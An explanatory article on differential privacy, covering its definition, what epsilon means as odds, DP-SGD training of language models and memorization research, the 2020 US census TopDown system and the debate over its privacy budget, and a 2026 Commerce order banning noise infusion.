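# What differential privacy costs when training frontier language models

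## What differential privacy promises and how a model is trained under it

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee about computations on personal data. It limits how much any one record can change the result, so that someone who sees the result can learn very little about whether the record was there or what it contained. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published the definition in 2006 for use with statistical databases. Statistical agencies and technology companies have since used it for official tables and data from phones, and researchers have applied it to training neural networks, including language models.

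Language models are an obvious candidate for differential privacy because they can repeat their training text. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), and much of the later work builds on their study. They generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and ranked them by several measures of suspiciously high confidence. They then checked 1,800 samples on the web and, with OpenAI's help, against the training data, and confirmed 604 distinct pieces of training text. Of these, 46 contained the names of people who were not in the news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. All of the text came from public web pages, but someone who posts a phone number for the users of a software project has not offered it to every chatbot user, and the same attack on a model trained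 on private messages would do more harm. GPT-2 is also small by present standards. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which reviews later findings, reports that extractable text increases with model size and with repetition in the data, and that researchers have reconstructed some copyrighted books almost completely from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

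Memorization is a model's ability to reproduce particular training text, to which it assigns an unusually high probability. Extraction means getting the model to output text it has memorized. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test, in which the tester gives the model 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a training document and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. Membership inference means trying to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. An attacker who extracts a record also learns that it was in the training data, so a limit on membership inference also limits extraction.

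A model can continue a passage correctly without having memorized it, because some text is easy to guess. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore compare training text with similar text that the model cannot have seen. On Wikipedia, the open model OLMo 2 32B reproduced unseen ten-token continuations about 24% as often as ones from its training data, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were false positives. A model can also hold information about a passage without reliably producing it under any prompt, so a failed extraction is no evidence that the passage is safe. DP's guarantee covers all attacks, including ones that nobody has invented yet, while extraction tests measure only what a particular attack finds.

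### The definition, and ε as odds

A randomized algorithm A satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here A is the entire training run, and A(D) is the model weights it produces from the dataset D. D′ is the same dataset with one record added or removed. Pr is the probability over the algorithm's random choices, with the data held fixed. S can be any set of outputs, such as all models that complete a certain name with the right phone number, and the inequality has to hold even for the set that would help an attacker most. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. It sets the factor e^ε (e is about 2.718) by which the two probabilities may differ. At ε = 0 the output would not depend on the data, so privacy would be perfect but the model would be useless.

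δ (delta) is the amount by which an algorithm may exceed the bound. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) use a worst case to explain why it must be very small in *How to DP-fy ML*, a practical guide from Google. An algorithm that reveals each record with probability δ would expose δ × n of n records on average, so δ should be far below 1/n. The Gaussian noise that developers use in training does not fail this catastrophically. When it exceeds the bound for one ε, it still satisfies the bound for a somewhat larger ε.

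The value of ε limits how well an attacker can tell whether a person's data were in the training set. Let S be the set of models on which a membership test returns "member", and suppose the test has a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning it returns "member" with probability 1% when the record was absent. By the inequality, it returns "member" with probability at most e^ε × 1%, plus δ, when the record was present. At ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.39, so the test identifies at most about 7.4% of members. An attacker who starts at even odds can reach odds of at most 7.39 to 1, which is a probability of about 88%. The table leaves out δ, which is negligible in practice.

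| ε | e^ε | Most members a test can catch at 1% false positives | Highest belief from an even prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 7.4% | 88% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | more than 99.99% | more than 99.99% |

At ε = 10, the first calculation gives an upper limit of 22,026%, which is no bound at all. Applying the inequality to the opposite verdict gives a very weak bound. The test returns "not a member" 99% of the time when the record is absent, so it must do so at least 99%/22,026 of the time when the record is present, or about once in 22,000 runs. The theorem guarantees nothing more at this false-positive rate. It meaningfully limits only tests that produce very few false positives. For example, a test with one false positive in a million can catch at most 2.2% of members.

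Yet ε = 10 is a common target, and there is a reasonable argument for it. The definition assumes an attacker who knows every other record and only has to work out whether this one was included. Extracting a record's contents is harder. Suppose a random ten-digit phone number occurs in only one record. Without that record, an attacker has a one in ten billion chance of guessing the number, and at ε = 10 including the record can raise this to at most about two in a million, plus δ. The argument depends on how little the attacker already knows. If the attacker has narrowed the number down to a hundred candidates, the starting chance is 1% and the bound again guarantees nothing.

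Experiments also suggest that training with a large ε can protect data in practice. Ponomareva and colleagues cite one in which training at ε = 320 cut successful extraction from language models fifteenfold, and another in which even an ε of a billion clearly reduced memorization. These results cover only the attacks that the experimenters tried, whereas DP was supposed to give a guarantee that holds for any attack. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) state that ε = 1,000 gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference. A developer who reports an ε of 10 or more is therefore relying largely on measurement and on the difficulty of the attacker's task, and less on the formal guarantee.

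Nothing people do with the output of a DP algorithm can weaken the guarantee, as long as they don't go back to the original data. A model trained with DP keeps its guarantee whatever prompts people give it, whatever else they know, and even if they download the weights.

### What counts as one record

Differential privacy (DP) is defined in terms of datasets that differ in one record, so someone has to decide what counts as a record, or the privacy unit. The natural unit in a census is a person, but a text corpus has no natural unit. The simplest way to apply DP to language models is sequence-level DP, which protects one row of a training batch, a fixed number of consecutive tokens. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that the sequence length then affects what the guarantee means, because the same ε protects 32 tokens in one run and 128 in another. The unit in *VaultGemma*, by Google's VaultGemma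 Team (2025), is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. User-level DP protects everything from one person, which is much closer to what people mean by privacy but much harder to provide.

Group privacy converts a guarantee for one record into a guarantee for a group of records. If k records belong to one person or contain the same secret, ε for the group grows to about k × ε, and δ grows to k × e^(kε) × δ. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of a user who contributes 20 examples to a model with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ per example. For that user, ε becomes 40 and δ becomes 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. Since e^40 is about 2 × 10¹⁷, the user has practically no protection, and even this weak guarantee required an extremely small δ per example. The same calculation applies to an address that appears on twenty web pages.

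Authors also define "differ" in two ways. Some compare datasets with one record added or removed, while others compare datasets with one record swapped for another. A swap is a removal plus an addition, so the same ε is roughly twice as strong a guarantee under the swapping rule. Two published values of ε are comparable only if they use the same unit and the same rule.

Composition is the rule that privacy losses add up when an analyst uses the same data repeatedly. Two releases from the same records, each with ε = 1, have a combined ε of 2. If the analyst splits the records into separate groups and uses each group once, the total loss is only the largest loss from any single release. Composition is why people speak of a privacy budget, since every table an agency publishes and every step of a training run uses some of it.

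Where the noise is added also matters. Under central DP, a trusted party, such as a statistical office or an AI developer, holds the true data and adds noise to what it releases. Under local DP, each person's device adds noise before anything leaves it, so nobody has to trust the collector. This makes the results much less accurate, as an old survey technique called randomized response illustrates. Each respondent tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer yes or no according to the second toss. A person with the trait being surveyed then answers yes with probability 3/4, and a person without it with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

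If a share p of respondents has the trait, the expected share of yes answers is 1/4 + p/2, so the analyst can correct for the coins. The coins still add random error, with a standard deviation of about 87 people among 10,000 respondents. A trusted office that holds the true answers can publish the same count at the same ε with noise of about 1.3 people. Local DP therefore works for simple counts over millions of phones but loses a lot of accuracy on anything more detailed. Private training of large language models generally uses central DP, in which the developer sees all the text and the guarantee protects against those who see the model.

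### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary training repeats one step many thousands of times. The program draws a batch of examples and computes the gradient, a list with one number per parameter that gives the direction in which the model's error grows fastest. It then moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. This method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) adapted an earlier private variant, DP-SGD, to deep networks. One step of DP-SGD goes as follows.

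1. Draw a batch at random. Each of the N examples enters with probability q = B/N, independently of the others, so that B is the expected batch size.
2. Compute the gradient g of each example separately.
3. Clip each gradient: divide g by max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is its length and C is a limit called the clip norm. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1 and keeps its direction, and a gradient of length 0.4 stays as it is.
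4. Average and add noise. In the original algorithm the program sums the clipped gradients, adds to every coordinate an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC, and divides the total by B. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
5. Update the parameters by a small step against this noisy average.

Clipping ensures that one example can shift the sum by at most C in any direction, and noise of size σC in every direction hides a shift of that size. Without clipping, a single unusual example could have an arbitrarily large gradient, which no fixed amount of noise would hide. Developers often clip gradients in ordinary training too, for stability, but there they can clip after averaging, which doesn't limit each example's contribution.

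Each step's guarantee covers one update, but a training run makes many thousands of updates on the same data. A procedure called the privacy accountant calculates ε for the whole run from the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate q, the number of steps T and a chosen δ. It doesn't use the data itself. Adding up the ε of every step would greatly overstate the privacy loss, because the noise is independent from step to step and is very unlikely to be highly revealing at every step. Abadi and colleagues instead track the privacy loss as a random variable, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of an output with and without the record. They bound its moments, which can be summed over the steps, and convert the total into ε at the end. For a sampling rate of 1%, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, this gives ε ≈ 1.26, whereas the best general composition theorem available at the time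 gave 9.34 for the same run.

Later accountants give even tighter bounds. In an example from Ponomareva and colleagues, with a million examples, batches of 5,000 and σ = 1, a single pass over the data gives ε = 0.59 and a hundred passes give ε = 4.62, so taking a hundred times as many steps raises ε about eightfold. Developers also run the calculation in reverse, fixing ε, the size of the dataset, the batch size and the number of steps, then solving for the least noise that achieves that ε.

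The accountant assumes that batches are drawn by random sampling, because uncertainty about which examples entered which batch strengthens the guarantee. This assumption often fails. Many training systems instead shuffle the data once and read through it in order, and the known guarantees for that method are weaker. Ponomareva and colleagues describe it as common, though inaccurate, to train this way and report the ε calculated for random sampling. In another respect the guarantee is conservative, because it covers an observer who sees the noisy gradient of every step, whereas most attackers see only the finished model. The strongest attacks on finished models still recover much less than the reported ε would permit.

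### Why the batches have to be large

The noise added in step 4 has a fixed size, while the sum of the gradients grows with the batch. Dividing by the batch size B leaves noise with standard deviation σC/B on each coordinate of the average gradient. When the clip norm C is 1, this equals σ/B, which McKenna and colleagues call the noise-batch ratio. They argue that this ratio is a better guide to how well the model learns than the noise multiplier σ, which governs the privacy of a step.

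For a model with a billion parameters, a clip norm of 1 and a noise multiplier of 1, the noise is a vector of a billion random numbers. Its length is close to the standard deviation of one entry times 31,600, which is roughly the square root of a billion. The averaged gradient has length at most 1, because each example's gradient is clipped to that length, and it is usually much shorter because the gradients of different examples point in different directions. With a batch of 1,000, the standard deviation is 0.001 and the noise has length 32, at least thirty times the length of the averaged gradient. With a batch of 500,000, the noise has length 0.06, so the averaged gradient can be longer than the noise.

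A small batch is somewhat less hopeless than the comparison of lengths suggests, because the noise is spread over a billion directions and its standard deviation along the true gradient is only 0.001. Over many steps, the noise partly cancels while a steady signal accumulates. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, treat noise that outweighs the gradient as inevitable in large models, but stress that training can still reach useful results. The noise in all the other directions still disturbs the parameters, however, and a larger batch is the most direct way to reduce it.

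Larger batches stop helping at some point, and the reason can be read off a theorem in Abadi and colleagues. For long training runs, the noise multiplier needed for a given ε is proportional to q × √(T × log(1/δ))/ε. Substitute B/N for q and divide by B to get the noise-batch ratio, and the batch size drops out:

σ/B is proportional to √(T × log(1/δ)) / (N × ε).

Increasing the batch size reduces the effect of the noise only up to a point, which McKenna and colleagues put at roughly N × √(ε/T), where N is the number of training examples and T is the number of steps. For a hundred million sequences, ε = 2 and 100,000 steps, this is a batch size of about 450,000, up to a constant factor. Beyond that point, a larger batch includes each example more often, which requires correspondingly more noise and cancels the gain. Only more data, fewer steps or a larger ε will then reduce the noise, so compute,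 data and privacy budget have to grow together.

### What the guarantee costs

The drawback people name first is lower utility, meaning a less accurate statistic or a model with worse loss and benchmark scores. The best private image classifier that Ponomareva and colleagues knew of, trained on ImageNet without extra data, reached 32.4% accuracy at ε = 8, while the same network without DP reached 76.8%. Some of this drop in accuracy is inherent, because if no single record can change the model much, the model cannot learn what only one record contains, such as a phone number or an obscure fact about a medieval charter. Carlini and colleagues likewise wrote that private training hurts accuracy because it fails to capture the long tail of rare cases. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) adds that DP-SGD can amplify existing biases, which one would expect wherever a minority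 supplies few of the examples.

The extra computation comes from larger batches and from computing a separate gradient for each example. At an equal number of steps, a batch of 500,000 takes 500 times as much computation as a batch of 1,000. Separate gradients add to this because machine-learning software is built to compute one gradient for a whole batch, and it runs slower when it has to compute and clip one for each example. Ponomareva and colleagues report slowdowns from about 25% with careful modern code to orders of magnitude with naive code, along with higher memory use. The data requirement follows from the formula above, where N is the number of privacy units. If a developer changes the unit from sequences to people, N may shrink, because a corpus of billions of sequences may come from far fewer people.

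The extra engineering that DP requires is easier to overlook. Developers of large models usually tune settings such as the learning rate on a small model and carry them over to the large one, since tuning at full size would be too expensive. Wang and colleagues show that a standard method for doing this fails under DP. As the layers get wider, the noise in them grows but the clipped gradient does not, so the signal makes up a shrinking share of each update. They derive corrected rules and test them on several kinds of network, including GPT-2. Much of what developers know about ordinary training needs similar correction before it works with clipping and noise.

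Finally, people have to agree on a value of ε, because no theorem determines it. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend three tiers for machine learning, with a person as the unit of privacy: ε up to 1 gives strong formal protection, up to 10 gives what they call reasonable protection, and anything higher gives weak protection, though better than none. They acknowledge that the middle tier reflects the "currently undocumented but still widely used goal" of practitioners. According to the table above, guarantees in that tier range from one that seriously hampers a membership test to one that barely constrains it. The value a project chooses within that range depends on how much accuracy its users will give up, and those users are often not the people whose records are at risk.

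## The 2020 US census: setting a privacy budget in public

The 2020 US census was among the largest uses of differential privacy so far, and the people affected by the results could watch the Census Bureau choose its ε. The Bureau must publish counts detailed enough for drawing voting districts, but federal law forbids it to reveal anyone's answers. From 1990 to 2010, its main way to prevent disclosure was record swapping, in which staff exchanged the locations of some households before compiling the tables. The Bureau kept the swapping rate secret. It decided in 2017 that such methods would not be enough for 2020, according to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022).

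### Rebuilding the 2010 records from the tables

The Bureau had long assumed that tables reveal less than individual records. It released individual records from 2010 only as a 10% sample, with no location more specific than an area of 100,000 people. But it published tables for every census block, and a block can have a single resident. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tested the Bureau's assumption in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*. Most of them worked or had worked at the Bureau.

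They used 34 of the 180 published sets of tables. Every count is a sum over unknown records, so the tables form a large system of equations with whole-number solutions, and optimization software can search for records that satisfy all of them. One block in South Dakota can be reconstructed without software because it has only one resident. One table lists him as white, another as a man aged 25 to 29, and a third as non-Hispanic.

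The block tables determine how many people of each sex and age group live in a block, so the only uncertainty is which race and ethnicity belong to which person. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, exactly one set of records fits the tables, and an attacker can prove this without any confidential data. Many reconstructions of the whole country fit the tables, and Muralidhar (2022) had objected in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that the number is practically infinite. But Abowd, Adams and colleagues calculated that none could differ from theirs in more than 20.1% of records nationwide.

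The reconstructed records had no names, so the team matched them by block, sex and age to a second file that did. They then copied the race and ethnicity from each reconstructed record to the matching named one and compared the result with the confidential answers. One version of the second file came from commercial data bought around 2010. The other used the census's own names, addresses, sexes and ages, to imitate a very well-informed attacker.

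| | Commercial data | Census-quality data |
|---|---|---|
| People matched | 166.1 million | 267.8 million |
| Race and ethnicity correct, using the reconstruction | 41.2% | 77.9% |
| Correct when guessing the block's commonest group | 45.9% | 76.6% |
| Correct when guessing in proportion to the block's groups | 39.9% | 66.3% |

An attacker with commercial data would have done better by guessing the most common group than by using the reconstruction. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper raised this objection in 2022, arguing that the Bureau had reported its matches without a comparison group and that chance would produce most of them.

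Abowd, Adams and colleagues accept that the national rates are similar, but accuse Ruggles and Van Riper of inflating chance matches by letting one record match several people. Their main reply is that the attack works on people for whom guessing fails. About 3.4 million people lived in blocks with only one possible reconstruction, differed from the block's most common race and ethnicity, and were the only person there of their sex and age group. Using census-quality data, the attack matched 2.4 million of them and identified race and ethnicity correctly for about 95% of those matched. Guessing the block's most common group was correct about 2.5% of the time, and proportional guessing about 20%.

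This is good evidence that the tables leaked individual answers, but weaker evidence of harm. With the commercial files, the attack correctly inferred the race and ethnicity of about 560,000 people in this group, but neighbours often know these already. The authors answer that other tables could expose a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or a household that has more people than its lease allows, but they did not attempt those reconstructions.

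They also tested alternatives on the 2010 data. When they swapped half of all housing units, the same attack was still correct for 78% of the vulnerable people it matched. With the DP system, at the settings the Bureau later chose for its more detailed tables, the attack was correct for 22%, about the same as proportional guessing.

### How TopDown works

The Bureau's DP system is built around a program called TopDown. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) describes how the program produced the redistricting file, the block-level counts that states use to draw districts.

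1. Take the true counts for the nation and for every state, county, tract, block group and block. For each area the program answers eleven groups of questions about people. The simplest is the total population. The most detailed has 2,016 cells, one for each combination of race, Hispanic origin, voting age and type of living quarters.
2. Add independent random noise to every count except those that the Bureau has decided to publish exactly. The noise comes from a whole-number version of the normal distribution.
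3. Fit the national table. The program finds the table without negative numbers that lies closest to the noisy national counts, giving more weight to counts with less noise, and then rounds it to whole numbers.
4. Fit the states in the same way, with the added condition that they sum to the national table. Then fit the counties within each state, and continue down to the blocks.
5. Write one artificial record for each person in the fitted tables, and compile the published tables from those records.

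Starting with the national total prevents errors from accumulating. If the program added noise with a variance of 1 to the count for each of 5.9 million blocks and summed the results, the national total would have a variance of 5.9 million, or a typical error of about 2,400 people. Splitting the same budget equally among six levels gives every count a variance of 6, including the national one.

The Bureau exempted three kinds of figures from the noise: each state's total population, the number of housing units in each block, and the number and type of occupied group quarters, such as prisons and dormitories, in each block. The state totals determine how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives. The Bureau already shares the other two counts with local governments, which help it update its address list. Neither the DP guarantee nor the published ε covers these exact figures.

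For its accounting, the Bureau uses a number called ρ (rho), from a variant of the definition known as zero-concentrated DP. A smaller ρ means stronger protection, and the ρ values of successive releases simply add up. Each ρ corresponds to a whole range of ε and δ pairs, of which the Bureau quotes the ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. A standard conversion is

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ)).

The variance of the noise on a count is 1 divided by the ρ allocated to it. In the final settings, ρ for the person tables was 2.56. Counties received 10.9% of that, and the total-population query received 76% of the counties' share. The noise on a county's total population therefore has a standard deviation of about 2.2 people and an average absolute error of about 1.7, close to the 1.75 that the Bureau measured.

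### Why small places gain people

The noise is as likely to lower a count as to raise it, so the noisy counts are unbiased. The bias comes from removing the negative counts. In the final settings, each of a block's 2,016 detailed cells received noise with a standard deviation of about 3.2. Almost all of those cells are truly empty, and nearly half of the empty ones come out negative. If the program simply raised the negative counts to zero, each empty cell would gain about 1.3 people on average, and an uninhabited block would appear to have about 2,500 residents.

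TopDown prevents anything so extreme by requiring the blocks to sum to a total already fixed for the larger area containing them. But any people added to empty cells must then be subtracted from fuller ones. Blocks that had no residents gained 2.7 on average, while half of the blocks with at least 1,000 residents lost 26 or more. To limit the problem, the developers made the program fit total populations before the details at most geographic levels.

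The Bureau could have avoided this bias by publishing the noisy counts unchanged, but its tabulation software needs one record per person and cannot handle negative counts. Because every table comes from the same artificial records, a total is also identical wherever it appears, as users of official statistics expect.

### From ε = 6 to ε = 19.61

The Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee set the budget. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *New DAS Phase*, its members are all senior career executives at the Bureau. Before deciding, the committee released several demonstration files, made by running the new system on 2010 data so that users could compare the results with published figures. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Memorandum 2019.25* (2019), which announced the first file, stated that the goal was the lowest ε that would support users' legitimate needs.

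| Release | ε for people | ε for housing | Total | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 and May 2020 | 4 | 2 | 6 | not used |
| September and November 2020 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.1885 |
| April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 | 1.095 |
| Final settings, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 | 2.63 |

The U.S. Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) gives an ε of 0.5 for housing in all four early releases, but the 2019 memorandum and the TopDown paper both give 2 for the first. The Bureau's totals also add two separately converted values of ε. Adding the ρ values before converting gives an ε of 11.14 for April 2021 and about 18.2 for the final settings. The guarantee covers a change to one person's record, which makes it stronger than the same ε under the add-or-remove rule.

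The U.S. Census Bureau kept the privacy budget low through 2020 so that users could see the effect of changes to the algorithm alone. The Bureau conceded in *The Road Ahead* that this had led some users to expect just as much noise in the final data.

The jump in April 2021 followed more than 600 experimental runs aimed at redistricting. Bureau staff wanted the share of the largest racial or ethnic group to stay within five percentage points of its true value in at least 95% of areas with 500 or more people. They searched for the smallest budget that met this target, one geographic level at a time, and arrived at ρ = 1.095. The Bureau announced the new budget in a court filing defending against a lawsuit described below.

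Users pushed the privacy budget up further. The April release drew 48 detailed comments, along with recommendations from two advisory committees. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Sets Key Parameters to Protect Privacy in 2020 Census Results* (2021) lists the main complaints: accuracy had fallen for tribal areas, errors differed between diverse and uniform areas, and figures for small towns, race and housing occupancy were too noisy. The executive committee met for four and a half hours in total between June 3 and June 8 and approved ε = 19.61. It refused requests for nearly perfect block counts, which would have left no room for protection. The Bureau published error figures for the new settings only afterwards, when users asked how the settings would affect them, according to its *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics* (2021).

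The committee also divided the person budget very differently among the levels.

| Level | Share of ρ, April 2021 | Share of ρ, final |
|---|---|---|
| Nation | 5% | 3% |
| State | 15% | 35% |
| County | 8% | 11% |
| Tract | 5% | 17% |
| Block group | 17% | 31% |
| Block | 51% | 4% |

Although state totals are exact, the state level also received a share of the budget, nearly all of it for measuring how a state's population divides between tribal areas and everywhere else. That measurement took about a third of the person budget. Total population and the table of race by Hispanic origin together received 85% of the tract share, whereas in April almost all of it had gone to the 2,016 detailed cells.

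The smaller block share strengthened the protection of a person's exact block even though the overall ε rose. If someone moves between two blocks in the same block group, only the block counts change. The ρ allocated to those counts fell from 0.53 to 0.10, so the corresponding ε fell from about 7.5 to about 3.2. The Bureau could allocate less to block counts because it had regrouped blocks inside the program to follow the boundaries of towns and tribal areas more closely.

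### The errors that remained

The Bureau measured the errors by applying the final settings to the 2010 census. The Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance and the 2020 Census Redistricting Data* (2023) gives an average error in total population of 4.9 people for blocks, 2.7 for towns and similar places, and 1.75 for counties. In places with fewer than 250 people, 90% of the errors were three people or fewer. Errors were larger for school districts, probably because the regrouping did not follow their boundaries. Counts for elementary districts with fewer than 1,000 residents were off by an average of 14.5 people, or 4.9%, and were 2.2% too high on average.

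An ordinary census also makes mistakes, by missing people or counting them twice. In one Bureau simulation, the average error from these mistakes was 5.4 people per block and 964 per county. Compared with that error, the noise is about the same size in blocks and hardly matters in counties. Another simulation estimated how much block counts would vary if the Bureau repeated the census under the same conditions. That variation averaged only 1.5 people, which is less than the noise.

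Counts by race are less accurate than total population counts. In an average tract, the total was off by 1.9 people, but the errors across all 126 combinations of race and Hispanic origin added up to 44. Block groups in the most diverse fifth were undercounted by 2.9 residents on average, while those in the least diverse fifth were overcounted by 1.7. These errors are small for areas that typically have more than a thousand residents. But the accuracy target covered only the largest group in each area, so an area could meet it even when the count of a small minority was badly wrong.

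The published 2020 data can look absurd for individual blocks. They show 392,921 blocks with people living in households but no occupied homes, and 101,127 blocks with children but no adults or group quarters. Because TopDown fits data on people and housing separately, the two may not agree. The Bureau advises users to combine blocks into larger areas.

### The redistricting studies

The best-known critique is a 2021 *Science Advances* paper by Kenny and colleagues. They drew simulated districts with the demonstration data and found that TopDown undercounted precincts with a mix of races or parties. They concluded that the errors would probably violate the "one person, one vote" standard as courts interpret it. They also reported that they could still predict individuals' race accurately, and took this as a sign that the noise was not protecting people.

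The last claim is the weakest. Abowd, Adams and colleagues give the example of Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7% of residents identified as white alone. Anyone can guess that a given resident is white, even if they never returned a census form. A prediction that is just as accurate without the person's record does not violate DP.

The finding about mixed precincts has stronger support, because the Bureau's own figures for diverse areas show the same pattern at the final settings. Districts combine many blocks, so errors of this size may not affect them. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues report that the data met the accuracy target for congressional and state legislative districts and for all 73 test cases supplied by the Justice Department. In districts where a minority group made up close to half of the population, its count changed by only a few people, and its share was as likely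 to move above half as below it.

Outside researchers mostly came to similar conclusions. *Census TopDown* (2022) tested the algorithm and a simplified copy, ToyDown, on reconstructed Texas data, and found evidence that mapmakers could still balance populations and courts could still detect racially polarized voting. In 2024 Kenny and several of the same colleagues compared TopDown with the old swapping method. They found the two about equally accurate, with errors that were generally no larger than those from other sources but sometimes substantial in places with few people. This conclusion is milder than that of their first paper, and it suggests that the 2010 data, which people had treated as exact, had comparable flaws that nobody outside the Bureau could measure.

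### Alabama, the demographers and the tribes

Alabama sued the Commerce Department, the Bureau's parent agency, in March 2021 to keep DP out of the redistricting data. Its best argument was that federal law requires the Bureau to give the states tabulations of their population, and the Bureau would be deliberately altering the numbers below the state level. The Bureau could answer that swapping had altered the data for three decades, and that the same body of law requires confidentiality. In June 2021 a three-judge federal court declined to block the method, largely because Alabama could not show that figures that did not yet exist had harmed it. The state dropped the case that September, so no court decided whether the law allows the noise.

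The demographers argued that researchers would certainly lose accuracy in small areas for a doubtful benefit, since the evidence of a threat consisted largely of matches that guesswork could reproduce. After the final budget was released, Ruggles also objected that the privacy protection was too weak. The Daily Herald's *Census releases guidelines for controversial privacy tool* quotes him as saying that the inventors of DP "regard such a high epsilon as pointless". The arithmetic partly supports him. At ε = 17.14, the factor e^ε is about 28 million, so the overall guarantee puts almost no limit on a membership test of the kind described in the previous section.

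The Bureau's best answer is that, in tests against TopDown, the reconstruction attack did hardly better than proportional guessing on the most exposed people. That result covers only one attack, but the formal guarantee is also tighter for particular facts, such as a person's exact block, than the total privacy budget suggests. DP researchers also value being able to inspect the method. The Bureau published TopDown's code and settings, so users can estimate the error in a figure, which they could never do with swapping. Desfontaines argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that this openness was part of the problem, because users could no longer ignore the noise in the data. The dispute is now about whether the Bureau may add noise at all, which the Commerce Department prohibited in June 2026.

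Tribes and civil rights groups had reasons to want both accurate counts and strong privacy protection. Even small errors matter for a reservation with a few hundred residents, and in consultations the Bureau heard about problems with the figures for American Indian, Alaska Native and Native Hawaiian areas. Voting-rights cases also depend on accurate counts of minorities. But members of small minorities are the easiest people to identify in a table. The Campaign Legal Center (2021), a voting-rights organisation, said the method changed because the old protections had failed against new threats. A 2022 comparison by Christ and others, which Abowd, Adams and colleagues cite, concluded that swapping "places a disproportionate privacy burden on minority groups".

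### How the number was chosen

The final ε came from accuracy targets and negotiation. To set the April budget, the staff decided how much accuracy they needed and then searched for the smallest ρ that would achieve it. When users asked for more accuracy, the committee increased the budget. The committee considered the privacy guarantees, but no step in the published procedure derives ε from an acceptable risk of exposure. Desfontaines, who supports DP, also describes the settings as chosen to make the data as useful as possible at an acceptable level of protection.

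The Bureau had little other basis for choosing ε. To derive it from harm, the Bureau would have needed to know how likely an attack was, what the attacker already knew and how much each disclosure would hurt someone. Its experiment had shown what an attacker could do, but not how often anyone would try. Accuracy could be measured, and mapmakers and tribal governments could point to the figures they needed. The 308 million people in the 2010 records had no comparable way to say how much protection they wanted.

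## The 2026 US order against adding noise to official statistics

On June 4, 2026, the US Commerce Department prohibited two of its agencies, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), from adding random noise to the statistics they publish. BEA produces the country's economic accounts, including gross domestic product. The prohibition, Department Administrative Order 216-26, took effect the same day, and the department gave the public no chance to comment. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) calls the order unprecedented.

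The order, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), distinguishes three kinds of disclosure avoidance. Coarsening means publishing less detail, for example by rounding, merging categories or giving ranges. The agencies must prefer it for every product. Suppression means withholding particular values. The agencies may use it only as a last resort, when the law rules out coarsening or when coarsening would substantially defeat the accuracy or usability of a product. Noise infusion, which the order defines as modifying a dataset by adding random values, "shall not be used for any statistical product".

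The ban covers much more than differential privacy (DP). Census Bureau leaders explained how they interpret it on August 2 at the Joint Statistical Meetings, an annual conference of statisticians. According to *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026), the Bureau also counts record swapping and most synthetic data as noise infusion, so it cannot return to the swapping it used before 2020.

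The Bureau may still use some random methods, such as probabilistic rounding. For example, a count of 13 might become 10 with probability 70% and 20 with probability 30%, so the average is still 13. The Bureau permits this because it leaves the underlying records intact, but that distinction is weak because TopDown also left the confidential records unchanged. Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, reports that the Bureau has ruled out probabilistic rounding for the 2030 census. For other products, the committee that set the 2020 privacy budget must approve each use.

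### Accuracy as a policy choice

The order makes accurate and objective information the department's primary goal. Acting Director George Cook defended it in August in the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, writing that DP had raised concerns that the statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy. Hart reports that at the August meeting, Cook called the order "a fairly blunt statement" that the Bureau will publish more or less what it has collected.

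Bureau leaders also argued that noise is hard to explain to users, whereas coarsening and suppression are visible. Someone who finds a blank cell or an age range knows what is missing, but can't tell by looking at a noisy count that it has been changed. This is a fair complaint about individual figures, and the 2020 blocks with children but no adults strengthened it. But users could estimate the typical error in a TopDown count, whereas a blank cell gives them no estimate.

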